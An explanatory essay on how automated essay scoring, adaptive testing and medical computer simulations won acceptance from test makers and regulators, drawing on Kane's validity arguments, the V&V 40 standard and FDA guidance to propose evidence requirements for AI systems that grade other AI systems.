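# How automated scoring won acceptance in high-stakes testing, and what AI systems that grade other AI systems should have to show

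## What it means for a machine's judgment to be accepted

A high-stakes test is a test whose result decides something important for a person or an institution, such as a licence to practise, a university place or a school's official rating. For most of the twentieth century, trained readers scored the essays in these tests, and committees of specialists assembled the questions that every candidate would face. Since the 1990s, computers have taken over much of this work. Medical regulators, who judge products rather than people, have also begun to accept computer simulations as part of the evidence on a drug or device. In each field, the machine's promoters had to persuade somebody that its output could substitute for something people already trusted.

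In essay scoring, the machine replaces a human reader. A scoring engine is software that scores constructed responses, which are answers that test takers write or speak instead of choosing from a list. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2022) describes such software as mimicking human scoring and attributes its spread to faster and cheaper results. Human readers use a rubric, a set of written rules linking the qualities of an answer to scores, while an engine may use much cruder measures. The first engine, Project Essay Grade of 1966, relied on the fourth root of the number of words, according to *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024).

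On a fixed-form test, everyone answers the same questions. An adaptive test scores each answer as it comes in and uses the result to pick the next question, usually a harder one after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong one. Many questions on a fixed form are far too easy or too hard for a given person and so provide little information about their ability, so an adaptive test can measure it more precisely in the same time. The US military began using an adaptive version of its selection battery operationally in 1992. ETS, a large American test maker, followed in 1993 with an adaptive version of the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, according to Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025), in *Technology-Based Assessment*. Two candidates may now answer different questions and receive the same score, and an admissions office has to believe that the two scores mean the same thing.

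In a simulated trial, the machine's output is evidence about a product. A manufacturer builds a computer model of, say, an implant under load or a group of patients with diabetes, tests the product in the model and submits the results to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration. The simulation replaces part of an animal or human study. Like an examination board, the regulator must judge whether a number from a machine can support a decision that used to rest on direct observation.

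AI developers have since run into a version of this problem. An AI grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores the output of an AI system, an approach research papers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use its scores to compare models, to choose which answers to reward in training and to help decide whether a model is fit for release, so the grader's errors affect all of those decisions. Test makers and medical regulators have decades of experience, including failures, in justifying a machine's output to people with reason to doubt it, and AI developers can use that experience to assess their own graders.

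### Reliability, validity and the construct

A score is reliable if the same person would get about the same result from another marker, on another day or with another set of questions. It is valid if it means what its users take it to mean. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) illustrates the difference with a ten-word spelling test. Different markers will nearly always give a pupil the same mark, so the marking is highly reliable. But a teacher learns little from the mark about how well the pupil writes, because spelling is one small part of writing.

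The construct is the ability or quality that the test maker wants to measure, which here is writing. A test can leave out much of its construct, as the spelling test leaves out argument, organisation and style. Specialists call this construct underrepresentation. Scores can also depend on something outside the construct, as when a marker gives higher marks for neat handwriting. Specialists call this construct-irrelevant variance.

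Machines are very consistent, so it is easy to mistake their reliability for validity. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run No More Marking, had been using AI judges on school writing for about a year when they reported that these judges' decisions agree with one another more than human judges' do. They add that a machine that measured only essay length would also be highly reproducible. Their evidence for validity includes results from Australian schools, where the AI judges' scores rose with age along almost the same curve that earlier research on children's writing had found, quickly at first and then more slowly. That is encouraging, though it comes from a company with a service to sell. Older children also tend to write longer essays, so a machine that only counted words might well have produced a similar curve.

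Validity also depends on how scores are used, so a claim that a scoring engine is "valid" is incomplete unless it names the use. Burstein and LaFlair, who work for Duolingo, which has its own English test, describe a general consensus that validity is a property of the interpretations and uses of scores. For example, a teacher can sensibly use the ten-word spelling test to decide which words to practise next week, but a college could not use it to decide who should study journalism.

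### Kane's validity argument

The usual way to set out such a claim goes back to the measurement theorist Michael Kane. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that the testing literature gave researchers plenty of advice on how to collect each kind of validity evidence but very little on which kind a particular test needed. Researchers were therefore likely to collect whatever was easiest, and they couldn't tell how much progress they had made. He compared them to the airline pilot in an old joke who reports that the plane is making excellent time, even though he has lost his compass and has no idea where he is.

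Kane's remedy was to write down the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision, including all its assumptions, and to focus research on the most doubtful ones. He called this reasoning the interpretive argument, and the case for believing it the validity argument. In practice the two are combined, and a validity argument is a chain of claims, each with its evidence, that leads from an answer to a score to a decision.

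Suppose a college uses an essay to place its new students. A student writes the essay, a scoring engine gives it 4 out of 6, and the college excuses the student from a remedial writing class. The college gets from the essay to the score by assuming that the rubric describes good writing and that the engine applies it accurately and without favouring any group. It gets from the score to an ability by assuming that the student would have earned about a 4 on another topic or another day, and that people who earn a 4 here can also write the papers that first-year courses require. To get from the ability to a decision, it has to believe that students at this level gain little from the remedial class, and it has to judge which mistake is worse, holding back a capable student or letting a weak one struggle. Kane pointed out that any justification for acting on scores includes value assumptions of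 this kind.

Other writers divide the chain into more steps. According to Burstein and LaFlair, Kane's minimum is three inferences: scoring, generalization (the score would hold up on another version of the test) and extrapolation (the score also indicates performance outside the test). In 2008, Carol Chapelle and colleagues used six inferences for the TOEFL, an English test universities use when admitting international students.

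However many steps the argument is divided into, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so strong evidence for one step cannot make up for a failure in another. Suppose the engine gives students who learned English late lower scores than their writing deserves. The college may have an excellent study showing that the remedial class helps weak writers, but the study does not help its case, because the engine has been sending the wrong people to the class. Burstein and LaFlair likewise conclude that if a scoring system is biased, the argument fails however good the rest of the evidence is.

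The argument can also fail at a later step. An engine might match human readers almost perfectly on a short personal essay, but if the college's courses require long papers written from sources, the college would still know little about how the student will cope. Or the scores might measure writing ability very well, but if students with a 3 do equally well in their courses whether or not they took the class, the cut-off has no justification. In each case, the argument for one use fails. A teacher might still use the same scores to decide which drafts to discuss in class, but that use would need its own, probably less demanding, argument.

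In *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (2024), Laura Aull, a writing scholar at the University of Michigan, applies Kane's idea to the single score. She treats an automated score as an argument about a piece of writing, with the features that the algorithm measures as its evidence. She cites ETS researchers who acknowledged in 2013 that scoring systems did not explicitly evaluate the validity of a writer's reasoning, the strength of the evidence or the accuracy of the information. A high score from one of those systems was therefore a conclusion about the whole essay based on only some of its qualities. Those systems predate large language models, so the 2013 observation does not settle what a language model can score. Aull does not treat human readers as a safe alternative. She cites research in which a typical reader undervalued answers in non-standard English that were functionally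 equivalent to answers in standard English. Developers usually train engines on human scores, so an engine can reproduce this bias, and doing so increases its agreement with human readers.

For this reason, comparison with human scores is not enough to justify a scoring engine. Bennett and Bejar (1997), in *Validity and Automated Scoring*, argued that developers should also give theoretical reasons for their design decisions. They wanted scoring examined together with the construct definition, the tasks, the test interface and the reporting of results, because a change in any of these can affect the others.

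### What the testing Standards require

The field's common rulebook is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American organisations have published it together since 1966, according to the *Testing Standards* page of one of them, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The other two are the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The current edition dates from 2014. The *Standards* are professional guidance and do not have the force of law.

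The 2014 edition has no section on technology-based tests. Its authors hold computer tests to the same requirements of technical quality as any other test, as Bennett and colleagues note. What they ask of automated scoring in particular stands in scattered provisions, several of which Wood, Yao and colleagues (2021) brought together in *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring*, a brief for the testing organisation ACT:

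- Under Standard 4.19, developers who use algorithms to score complex answers should document the characteristics of answers at each score level, along with the theoretical and empirical bases for using the algorithms.
- Under Standard 6.8, those responsible for scoring should document the accuracy of the algorithm and of the scoring process.
- A comment on Standard 3.8 asks for a review of scoring algorithms for possible bias, and for an evaluation of the precision and validity of automated scores in all relevant subgroups of test takers.

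The word "theoretical" in Standard 4.19 matters because an engine that predicted readers' scores from word count alone might have a respectable empirical basis, high agreement with readers, but would have no theoretical basis, since length is not what makes writing good. A comment on Standard 2.7, which covers scoring by subjective judgment, contains a related warning that a candidate's overall score can be unreliable even when two raters agree closely on every essay, because the candidate's performance varies from task to task.

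These provisions set no pass mark, and the numerical thresholds that testing companies apply come from the research literature, much of it from ETS. Wood and colleagues found no single set of standards for automated scoring and had to assemble ten of their own from sixteen sources. Access is also an unresolved problem, because outside users can hardly check the theoretical basis of an algorithm that its owner keeps secret. In its announcement of the 2014 edition, *New Edition of Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, AERA pointed to a tension between the use of proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them, and gave automated essay scoring as an example.

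A revision of the Standards is under way but unpublished. The three organisations named its committee in June 2024, in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a joint session on the revision for 10 April. For another session in the same series, AERA and NCME scheduled a presentation of major changes proposed for the chapters on operations, including scoring, and invited members' reactions. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI, machine learning and automation. The newest English edition on the official download page is from 2014, so anyone who validates a language model as a scorer must for now work from a text that predates such models.

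### Four kinds of acceptance

A validity argument has to convince several parties, who can reject it at different points. The body that runs a test decides whether to adopt the machine. In some fields a regulator has to approve it. Individuals may then challenge its results through appeals and lawsuits, and the people it scores may or may not tolerate it.

The decision to adopt automated scoring can be largely internal to the organization that uses it. In Texas, an engine scores written answers on the state tests, and low-confidence answers go to human scorers. The Texas Education Agency runs the programme and also published the evaluation of it, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024). The agency found the scoring accurate, reliable and fair, and reported that every item met its full set of performance criteria. Similarly, a company that builds an AI grader commonly decides for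 itself whether to rely on it.

A regulator is an outsider with the power to refuse. Simulated trials need a regulator's acceptance because a manufacturer convinced by its own model still cannot sell the product without permission. Educational tests can need it too. Bennett and colleagues record that Oregon had to obtain approval for an adaptive version of its federally mandated school test, and had done so by 2007.

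Appeals and lawsuits shift attention from average agreement to individual scores. A candidate who has lost a licence over one essay will not care much that the engine agreed with human readers on a hundred thousand others. The candidate wants to know whether this score is right, who will review it and how the engine produced it. A company that keeps its algorithm secret may be unable to answer the last question satisfactorily.

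No formal procedure or date marks when the people being scored come to tolerate machine scoring. If they don't tolerate it, this shows up in complaints, in teachers' opposition and eventually in politics.

People can accept a machine's judgment in one of these senses but not another. Testing bodies use automated essay scoring widely, yet the writing educators whom Aull discusses still object that an engine cannot treat writing as something one person addresses to another for a purpose. Support for a particular test can also fall while support for testing by computer holds. Groups of American states developed the Smarter Balanced and PARCC tests, which are computer-based school tests, with federal money and first gave them operationally in 2015. Membership of both groups later fell substantially, which Bennett and colleagues attribute mainly to political pressure, but many of the states turned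 to computer-based tests of their own. People can also tolerate a machine that deserves less trust than it gets. For example, candidates may be content with an engine that returns generous marks within seconds, regardless of what those marks measure.

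## Deciding how much evidence a use requires

A test maker who writes out a validity argument learns which claims need evidence, but not how much. Medical regulators and device makers have a written procedure for deciding how much evidence a simulated (*in silico*) trial needs. The same simulation program may need a few days of checking for one purpose and years of patient data for another.

### The V&V 40 procedure

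In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for deciding whether a computer model of a medical device is credible enough for a given purpose. V&V stands for verification and validation. Earlier ASME standards described good practice in checking simulations of solids and fluids but gave engineers no procedure for deciding when they had checked enough. Manufacturers and regulators wrote V&V 40 together to provide one.

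The manufacturer first states the question of interest, which is the decision or concern that the model will help to settle. The question must be about the world and fairly narrow. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), the slides from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) webinar, gives "Is the device safe?" as an example of a question that is too broad. A better one is whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads the manufacturer expects.

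The manufacturer then defines the context of use, which is the model's exact role and scope in answering that question. This definition covers what the model represents, which outputs matter and what other evidence the manufacturer will use. In the implant example, engineers might combine the simulation with physical fatigue tests to estimate a margin of safety. If they dropped the physical tests, the context of use would change even though the software stayed the same, and the manufacturer would have to repeat the assessment.

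The manufacturer then rates the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. It is low when a doctor consults a simulation alongside scans and an examination, and high when the simulation alone determines the diagnosis. The consequence of a wrong decision ranges from inconvenience to serious injury or death, and its rating should reflect how likely the harm is as well as how severe. Together the two ratings give the model risk, which is the possibility that the model will contribute to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk varies with how the model is used, so an excellent model can carry a higher risk than a crude one if more depends on its output.

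The risk rating determines the credibility goals. V&V 40 divides the checking into credibility factors and gives each one a scale of increasing rigour. One factor is the number of physical samples that engineers test against the model's predictions. The lowest level requires one sample, the middle level several, and the highest enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. A medium model risk would justify the middle level. The manufacturer sets a goal for every relevant factor before starting the checks.

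Verification checks the computation. Most simulations approximate equations that nobody can solve exactly by cutting time and space into small steps. Developers look for programming errors by running the software on problems with known answers, such as the bending of a simple beam. They also estimate the error these steps introduce. If halving the steps noticeably changes the predicted stress, the steps were too coarse.

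To validate a model, developers compare its predictions with measurements from a laboratory bench, animals or patients. They must not have used the same measurements to build or tune the model, because a model adjusted to fit some data will usually fit those data well.

Developers also have to work out how uncertain the predictions are, since they never know the inputs exactly. Materials vary from batch to batch, and bodies from patient to patient. Developers therefore run the model across the plausible range of each input and report a range of results. Suppose an implant breaks at a stress of 100 units and the model predicts a stress of 80. A range of 75 to 85 supports the design, but a range of 55 to 105 leaves open whether the implant would break.

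The manufacturer also has to assess applicability, which is whether the validation evidence is relevant to the intended use. A model that matched bench tests on a small implant may be wrong about a large one in a heavy patient. If the case for the model is too weak, the manufacturer can improve the model, collect more evidence or narrow the context of use, and then reassess it.

### What the FDA added in 2023

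The FDA's guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, finalized in November 2023, builds on V&V 40. Its recommendations to manufacturers are not binding. It covers models based on physics or other first principles, but not purely statistical models or machine learning.

The main change is in what counts as evidence. V&V 40 tacitly assumed that engineers would validate a model with new, well-controlled bench tests. That is sensible for some questions. In the FDA's transcript of the webinar (2024), Pathmanathan gives the example of a metal implant that heats up inside an MRI scanner, where researchers would find it very difficult to check the predictions on patients. But other models simulate a whole population of patients, or run inside a device and advise a doctor, and a bench test may provide little evidence of whether those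 models are right.

The FDA lists eight categories of credibility evidence. Two concern the computation: code verification results, and estimates of numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of the intended use. Three are validation against bench tests, against animals or individual patients, and against data on a whole population. Another is a good fit after developers have calibrated the model, or tuned it to known data. The last two are realistic behaviour that the developers did not build in, and arguments that the model's equations and assumptions are plausible. The agency doesn't rank the categories, although Pathmanathan says calibration results often complement validation. The FDA recommends that every submission include some evidence on the code, some on numerical error and some on the model's ability to reproduce the real world.

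Manufacturers also have to justify their evidence twice. Before the work starts, they explain why the planned evidence would be sufficient if it turned out as expected, and the FDA encourages them to submit that plan for comment. Afterwards, they explain why the evidence they obtained is sufficient. A manufacturer that misses one of its goals may still argue that the model is good enough, for example because the predictions stay far from any safety threshold.

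This leaves a great deal to judgment. The manufacturer proposes its own risk rating, and a lower rating means less work. The FDA has not published a required level of credibility for each type of submission, and decides case by case. The early meeting is the main safeguard, because a reviewer can dispute a rating or a goal before anyone knows the results. After that, both sides have reasons to find the results adequate or inadequate.

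### One simulator, two uses

Suppose a company is developing an insulin pump that doses automatically for people with type 1 diabetes. It has two prototype programs for controlling the pump, and it uses a simulator of human blood sugar to choose which one to test in an animal study. A year later, it proposes to skip the animal study for its next program and go straight from the simulator to a trial in people.

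| | Choosing between prototypes | Replacing the animal study |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which program should the company test in animals? | Is the program safe enough to try in people? |
| Other evidence | Little now, but animal and human studies will follow | Little before the first person uses it |
| Model influence | High | High |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Low: lost time and money | High: volunteers could suffer dangerously low blood sugar |
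| Model risk | Low to medium | High |

The model's influence is high both times. The risk rises because a mistake now has more serious consequences, with no other check between the simulator and a volunteer.

For the first use, the company needs reasonable assurance that the software works and that the simulator can tell a better program from a worse one. It could simulate a few older programs whose performance it already knows and check whether the simulator ranks them correctly. The simulator might overestimate everyone's blood sugar by 10% and still identify the better prototype, since the error would affect both prototypes in much the same way.

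The same error could be dangerous in the second use, because the company now needs accurate values. If a program lets blood sugar fall to a harmful level and the simulator reports a figure 10% higher, the program may look safe. The company must therefore compare predicted and measured blood sugar in real patients, using data that weren't used to build the simulator. It needs enough patients for a statistical comparison, and they must resemble the volunteers in age and response to insulin. The comparison should include the situations in which pumps do harm, such as a missed meal or a faulty sensor reading.

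The numerical checks and the uncertainty analysis also become more demanding. For the prototypes, an average result for each might be enough. Before a human trial, the company should report how many virtual patients fall below a dangerous level and how much that number changes when it varies the uncertain inputs. Under the 2023 guidance, the company would also write the plan in advance, discuss it with the FDA and submit a separate report on the model's credibility.

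However well the simulator performs, it can replace only the part of the animal study that it models. An animal study might also reveal a leaking tube or inflamed skin. A blood sugar simulator models neither, so the company would need to test for them separately.

### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

A real simulator took this second step in 2008, ten years before V&V 40. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova had built a model of blood sugar in type 1 diabetes to speed up work on the artificial pancreas, a closed loop in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program calculates an insulin dose and a pump delivers it. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the body over years, while too much can cause hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), which can make a person unconscious within hours.

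The model follows glucose from a meal through the stomach and gut into the blood, and a linked set of equations describes insulin. Values such as absorption rate and insulin sensitivity differ from person to person, and a virtual patient is one complete set of these values. According to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, the researchers drew each set from a joint distribution, which describes how the values vary both individually and together. If they had drawn every value separately, they could have produced combinations that rarely occur in real people.

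The simulator had 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* describes generating the adults first, around a nominal value for insulin sensitivity, and then raising or lowering that value to generate the two younger groups. The simulator also imitated errors in the sensor and the pump, so a control program could not succeed just by relying on perfect readings. The review *Diabetes Technology* reports that a full day of treatment took under two seconds to simulate. At that speed, a developer could run all 300 patients through a day in less than ten minutes.

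The review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that in 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop insulin control. Developers could then go straight from simulation to a human trial, but they still had to run the human trial.

The reasons for accepting the simulator for this purpose are fairly clear. Its 300 virtual patients covered much of the variation among people with diabetes, which a handful of animals cannot do. Developers could also test dangerous situations on them without hurting anyone. An error in the simulator would probably be discovered in an early human trial, where staff can watch the participants and step in.

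The 2008 version had such an error. It underestimated hypoglycaemia, the most dangerous outcome, so a control program that gave slightly too much insulin could look safer in the simulator than it would be in a person. *A statistical virtual patient population* describes three changes that Dalla Man and colleagues made in 2013. They made the effect of insulin non-linear once glucose fell below a threshold. They added glucagon, a hormone the body releases to raise low blood sugar. They also changed the rules for calculating each virtual patient's insulin dose (the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate and the correction for high readings) so that blood sugar after meals behaved more realistically.

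The simulator's 2008 and 2013 versions also produced exactly the same glucose curve for a given meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*. This made them much better suited to simulating a single meal than a whole day. Real patients' insulin sensitivity changes during the day, and many have an early-morning rise in blood sugar, known as the dawn phenomenon. Visentin and colleagues added both in a 2017 version, whose daily glucose curves closely matched recordings from real patients' sensors.

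Neither correction proves the FDA was wrong in 2008. The agency had accepted the simulator for one step, with human trials still to come, and that limit reduced the harm an undetected error could do. If the FDA had also let simulations replace those trials, developers might have first discovered the missing hypoglycaemia in ordinary patients at home. The episode still shows the risk of relying on average accuracy, because a simulator can reproduce most of a patient's day well and be wrong in the few hours that matter most for safety.

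Later descriptions of an acceptance can easily leave out its limits. *A statistical virtual patient population* calls the program simply "FDA-approved". *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes it as an accepted substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, such as artificial pancreas systems, new types of insulin and glucose sensors. That description covers more than closed-loop control, though it is still limited to preclinical use. The researchers first modelled how the body absorbs a new long-acting insulin, using data from patients who had taken repeated doses, rather than assume that the existing simulator could handle it.

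### VICTRE, a simulated breast-imaging trial

The UVA/Padova simulator replaced a step before human trials. In a project called VICTRE, FDA researchers tried to reproduce a human trial. Aldo Badano and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2018. Pathmanathan cites VICTRE as an example of an in silico clinical trial.

Badano's team used simulation to study whether digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at several angles, could replace ordinary digital mammography. A manufacturer had already addressed this question in a trial with human patients and radiologists. The team generated 2,986 virtual patients, whose breasts varied in size and density roughly as they do among women who attend screening. They inserted a lesion in some of these patients, either a spiky mass or a cluster of tiny calcium deposits called microcalcifications.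 They then simulated X-rays passing through each breast for both machines and had a computer program, in place of radiologists, look for the lesions.

They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader will rate a randomly chosen image with a lesion as more suspicious than one without. A reader who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. In the simulation, tomosynthesis raised the AUC by 0.059 on average, a clear advantage.

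For masses, the simulated gain was 0.090, against 0.065 in the human trial. For microcalcifications, the simulation found a gain of 0.027, while the human trial had found a loss of 0.047. The team judged the two trials consistent because tomosynthesis did relatively better on masses in both. That is fair for the overall pattern, but the microcalcification results had opposite signs, and the human result was imprecise, with a standard error of 0.032. The loss in the human trial could be due to chance, or the simulation could have missed something that makes these deposits harder for radiologists to see in tomosynthesis. A regulator cannot determine from this comparison which explanation is right.

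The human trial also came first, so the researchers were reproducing a known result. Predicting the result beforehand would have been a harder test. VICTRE is good evidence that a simulation can reproduce the main finding of one imaging trial, but much weaker evidence that the FDA could have done without the human trial, because that trial is how we know the finding was right.

### What simulation has not replaced

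*Diabetes Technology* promotes the diabetes simulator but warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in patients. It describes the simulator as a way to try extreme situations, check that a control program is stable and discard poor designs. A program that fails on virtual patients should probably be rejected, but success there justifies only a trial in people.

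Simulation has not removed the need for measurements either. Developers need human data to choose the range of virtual patients and separate human data to validate them. They often have to collect more patient data when a model covers a new treatment. A sponsor using a model's output as evidence of a treatment's benefit may need one or more randomised trials to show that a predicted change corresponds to a real one. Simulation can save much time only after that work is done, on later products for which the model is still valid.

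An accurate average may also not be enough to support a decision about one person. Researchers can validate a virtual population by showing that it has the same average and spread as real patients, without matching any virtual patient to a real one. That may be enough to compare two pumps across a population, but a doctor setting the dose for one patient needs evidence that the model predicts that patient's response.

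### Drug regulators and AI models, to 2026

A model that learns from data raises problems that V&V 40 did not have to address. In a model of an implant, known physical laws limit how wrong the predictions can be, and the error usually changes gradually as the inputs change. A neural network has no such assurance, so it might be off by 10% for one patient and 100% for another who looks almost the same. Its accuracy can also decline when new patients differ from those in its training data, a problem known as data drift.

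In January 2025, the FDA proposed a procedure for such models in a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The guidance covers AI whose output supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used for drug discovery or for office work such as drafting a submission. The first three of the procedure's seven steps come from V&V 40: define the question of interest, define the context of use and assess the model risk. The sponsor then plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

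The FDA illustrates the risk rating with two invented cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The model alone would decide, so its influence is high. A wrong decision could leave someone without treatment during a dangerous reaction, so the consequence is also high, and the model risk is therefore high.

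In the other case, an AI system inspects images of vials to check that each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, and the FDA rates the consequence as high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch before releasing it, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium. The sampling doesn't change the consequence rating, because that rating covers the whole decision, whatever the model's part in it. A sponsor who can't make a mistake less harmful can still lower the risk by adding an independent check. A developer could rate the uses of an AI grader in the same way.

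The rating determines how much the sponsor has to disclose and how strict the acceptance criteria should be. For a low-risk model, the FDA may ask for minimal information. For a high-risk model, it may want a full account of the model's structure, its training and the data behind it, including whether those data represent the patients concerned. In some contexts of use, the agency also expects sponsors to keep checking a model after deployment because of data drift.

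The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described the document as a draft at the end of June 2026, and Drug Discovery News listed it in July as awaiting finalisation. The FDA has many cases to draw on, since its drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

The drug industry does have a final guideline on models in general. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, adopted M15 on 29 January 2026. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that the final text differed little from the 2024 draft. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published it as the *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), and it took effect in the European Union on 23 July. The FDA issued the same text in June as non-binding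 guidance, with a notice titled *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026).

M15 covers methods ranging from equations for a drug's passage through the body to machine learning. It uses concepts from V&V 40. Sponsors rate influence, consequence and risk as low, medium or high, and justify each rating in writing. When influence and consequence differ, M15 has no fixed formula for combining them, and the more important one may decide the overall risk rating. Under this rule, a regulator could reasonably rate the vial inspector's risk as high if the batch samples were small.

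Sponsors must also rate model impact, which is how far their approach departs from what regulators normally expect. A familiar type of dose calculation would rate low, and a simulation that replaces a customary clinical study would rate high. This rating is meant to bring unusual proposals to regulators' attention early, while the sponsor can still run the customary study if regulators object. It doesn't affect the model risk.

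European regulators had tied evidence to risk before M15. In a 2018 guideline on models of how the body absorbs and processes drugs, the EMA said that how closely predictions must match observations depends on the regulatory impact of the result. European practice also separates technical from clinical validation. For a wearable sensor that records how patients walk, technical validation establishes that the sensor measures walking speed accurately, while clinical validation establishes that a change in speed reveals something about the patient's disease or treatment. Testing has a similar distinction between consistent scores and meaningful ones, and a model may need both kinds of evidence.

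So far, the EMA and the FDA have agreed on ten principles for AI, published in January 2026 as *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. It is hard to predict when the FDA will finish its more detailed guidance. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, Marty Makary, who had promoted AI within the agency, stepped down in 2026, and that its chief AI officer also left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority.

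## Bringing a machine into essay scoring by stages

Testing companies were at first as cautious with scoring engines as the FDA had been with the diabetes simulator. On the big admissions tests, they initially used engines only where a human reader also helped determine every score, and later let an engine score most answers alone. In V&V 40's terms, the engine's influence grew while the consequence of a wrong score stayed the same. How dangerous that is depends on the mistakes engines make, which depend on how they work.

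### How an engine turns an essay into a score

Ellis Page, who introduced Project Essay Grade in 1966, looked for things a computer could count that tended to go with good writing, and did not try to make the computer understand the essay. He called the qualities he cared about, such as fluency, "trins" (for intrinsic), and the countable stand-ins "proxes" (for approximations). Human readers scored a set of essays, and Page used regression, a method of predicting one quantity from others, to find the weights for his proxes that best reproduced the readers' scores.

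A toy engine with a single prox, the number of words, shows the method. Suppose readers have scored four essays on a scale of 1 to 6:

| Essay | Words | Readers' score | Engine's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 1.9 |
| B | 200 | 3 | 2.8 |
| C | 300 | 3 | 3.7 |
| D | 400 | 5 | 4.6 |

Regression finds the straight line that makes the squared errors add up to as little as possible. Here the line is:

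score = 1.0 + 0.9 × (words ÷ 100)

A new essay of 350 words gets a predicted score of 1.0 + 3.15 = 4.15, which rounds to 4. If the student pads it with another 100 words, the prediction rises to 5.05, which rounds to 5. The engine also copies its readers' severity. If they had marked every essay one point lower, the first number in the formula would have been 0 instead of 1, and every future student would lose a point too.

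Page used the fourth root of the word count instead of the count itself, so padding helped a long essay less than a short one. Adding 100 words to a 100-word essay raises the fourth root by about 0.6, but adding them to a 700-word essay raises it by less than 0.2.

English teachers disliked automated essay scoring from the start. Williamson (2024), in *Validity of Automated Scoring*, an essay first published in 2003, describes a hostile response in 1969 that closely resembled the objections of his own day. He also complains that the critics seldom addressed the evidence that the scoring engines' developers had published.

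By the late 1990s, software could analyse sentences well enough to measure features closer to what readers value. The best-known engine of this second generation is e-rater, which ETS developed. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, written while she was a researcher at ETS, lists grammar, word usage, mechanics, style, organization and development among the qualities on which it can give feedback. An engine of this kind still combines its measurements mathematically into a score. Suppose a larger set of essays had given the toy engine this formula:

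score = 1.5 + 0.8 × (words ÷ 100) − 0.2 × (errors per 100 words)

A 350-word essay with three errors per 100 words would get 3.7, which rounds to 4. With eight errors per 100 words, it would get 2.7, which rounds to 3. Stating that the Second World War ended in 1845 would not change the score. Zhang acknowledged that the engines of 2013 also could not directly assess creativity or a writer's awareness of the audience.

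Sixty years after Page, many of these features are still proxies. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists examples of what ETS's current engine measures in an email-writing task. The content features include the number of sentences, which helps to indicate how well a candidate has developed an idea, as well as the text's coherence and its similarity to the question. The features for social conventions such as politeness include words like "could" and "perhaps".

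In the third generation, developers no longer choose the features. They train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, on essays that humans have scored, and the training finds patterns in the text that predict the scores. Many developers start from a language model that has already learned the patterns of ordinary prose from a vast amount of text. They can also give a large language model the rubric and a few scored examples and ask it for a score. These engines can respond to meaning in a way that a word count cannot, but nobody can read the reason for a score from a short list of weights. Developers have to test for weaknesses, such as rewarding padding, that anyone can see in the toy engine.

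### Four roles for an engine

In the most cautious role, the engine checks a human reader, with each scoring the essay separately. On the GRE, as Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe it, the human score stands if the two agree. If they don't, a second person reads the essay and the candidate gets the average of the two human scores. PowerScore, a test-preparation company, puts the permitted gap at half a point. If the reader gives a 4 and the engine gives 4.3, the candidate gets a 4. If the engine gives 5.2 instead, a second person reads the essay, and if that reader gives a 5, the candidate gets 4.5.

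An engine's error in this role usually leads only to an unnecessary second reading. An error is more serious when the engine and the reader both make it. A tired reader may give a long, empty essay a 5, and an engine that scores longer essays higher may also give it a 5. Nobody then reads the essay again, so the wrong score stands.

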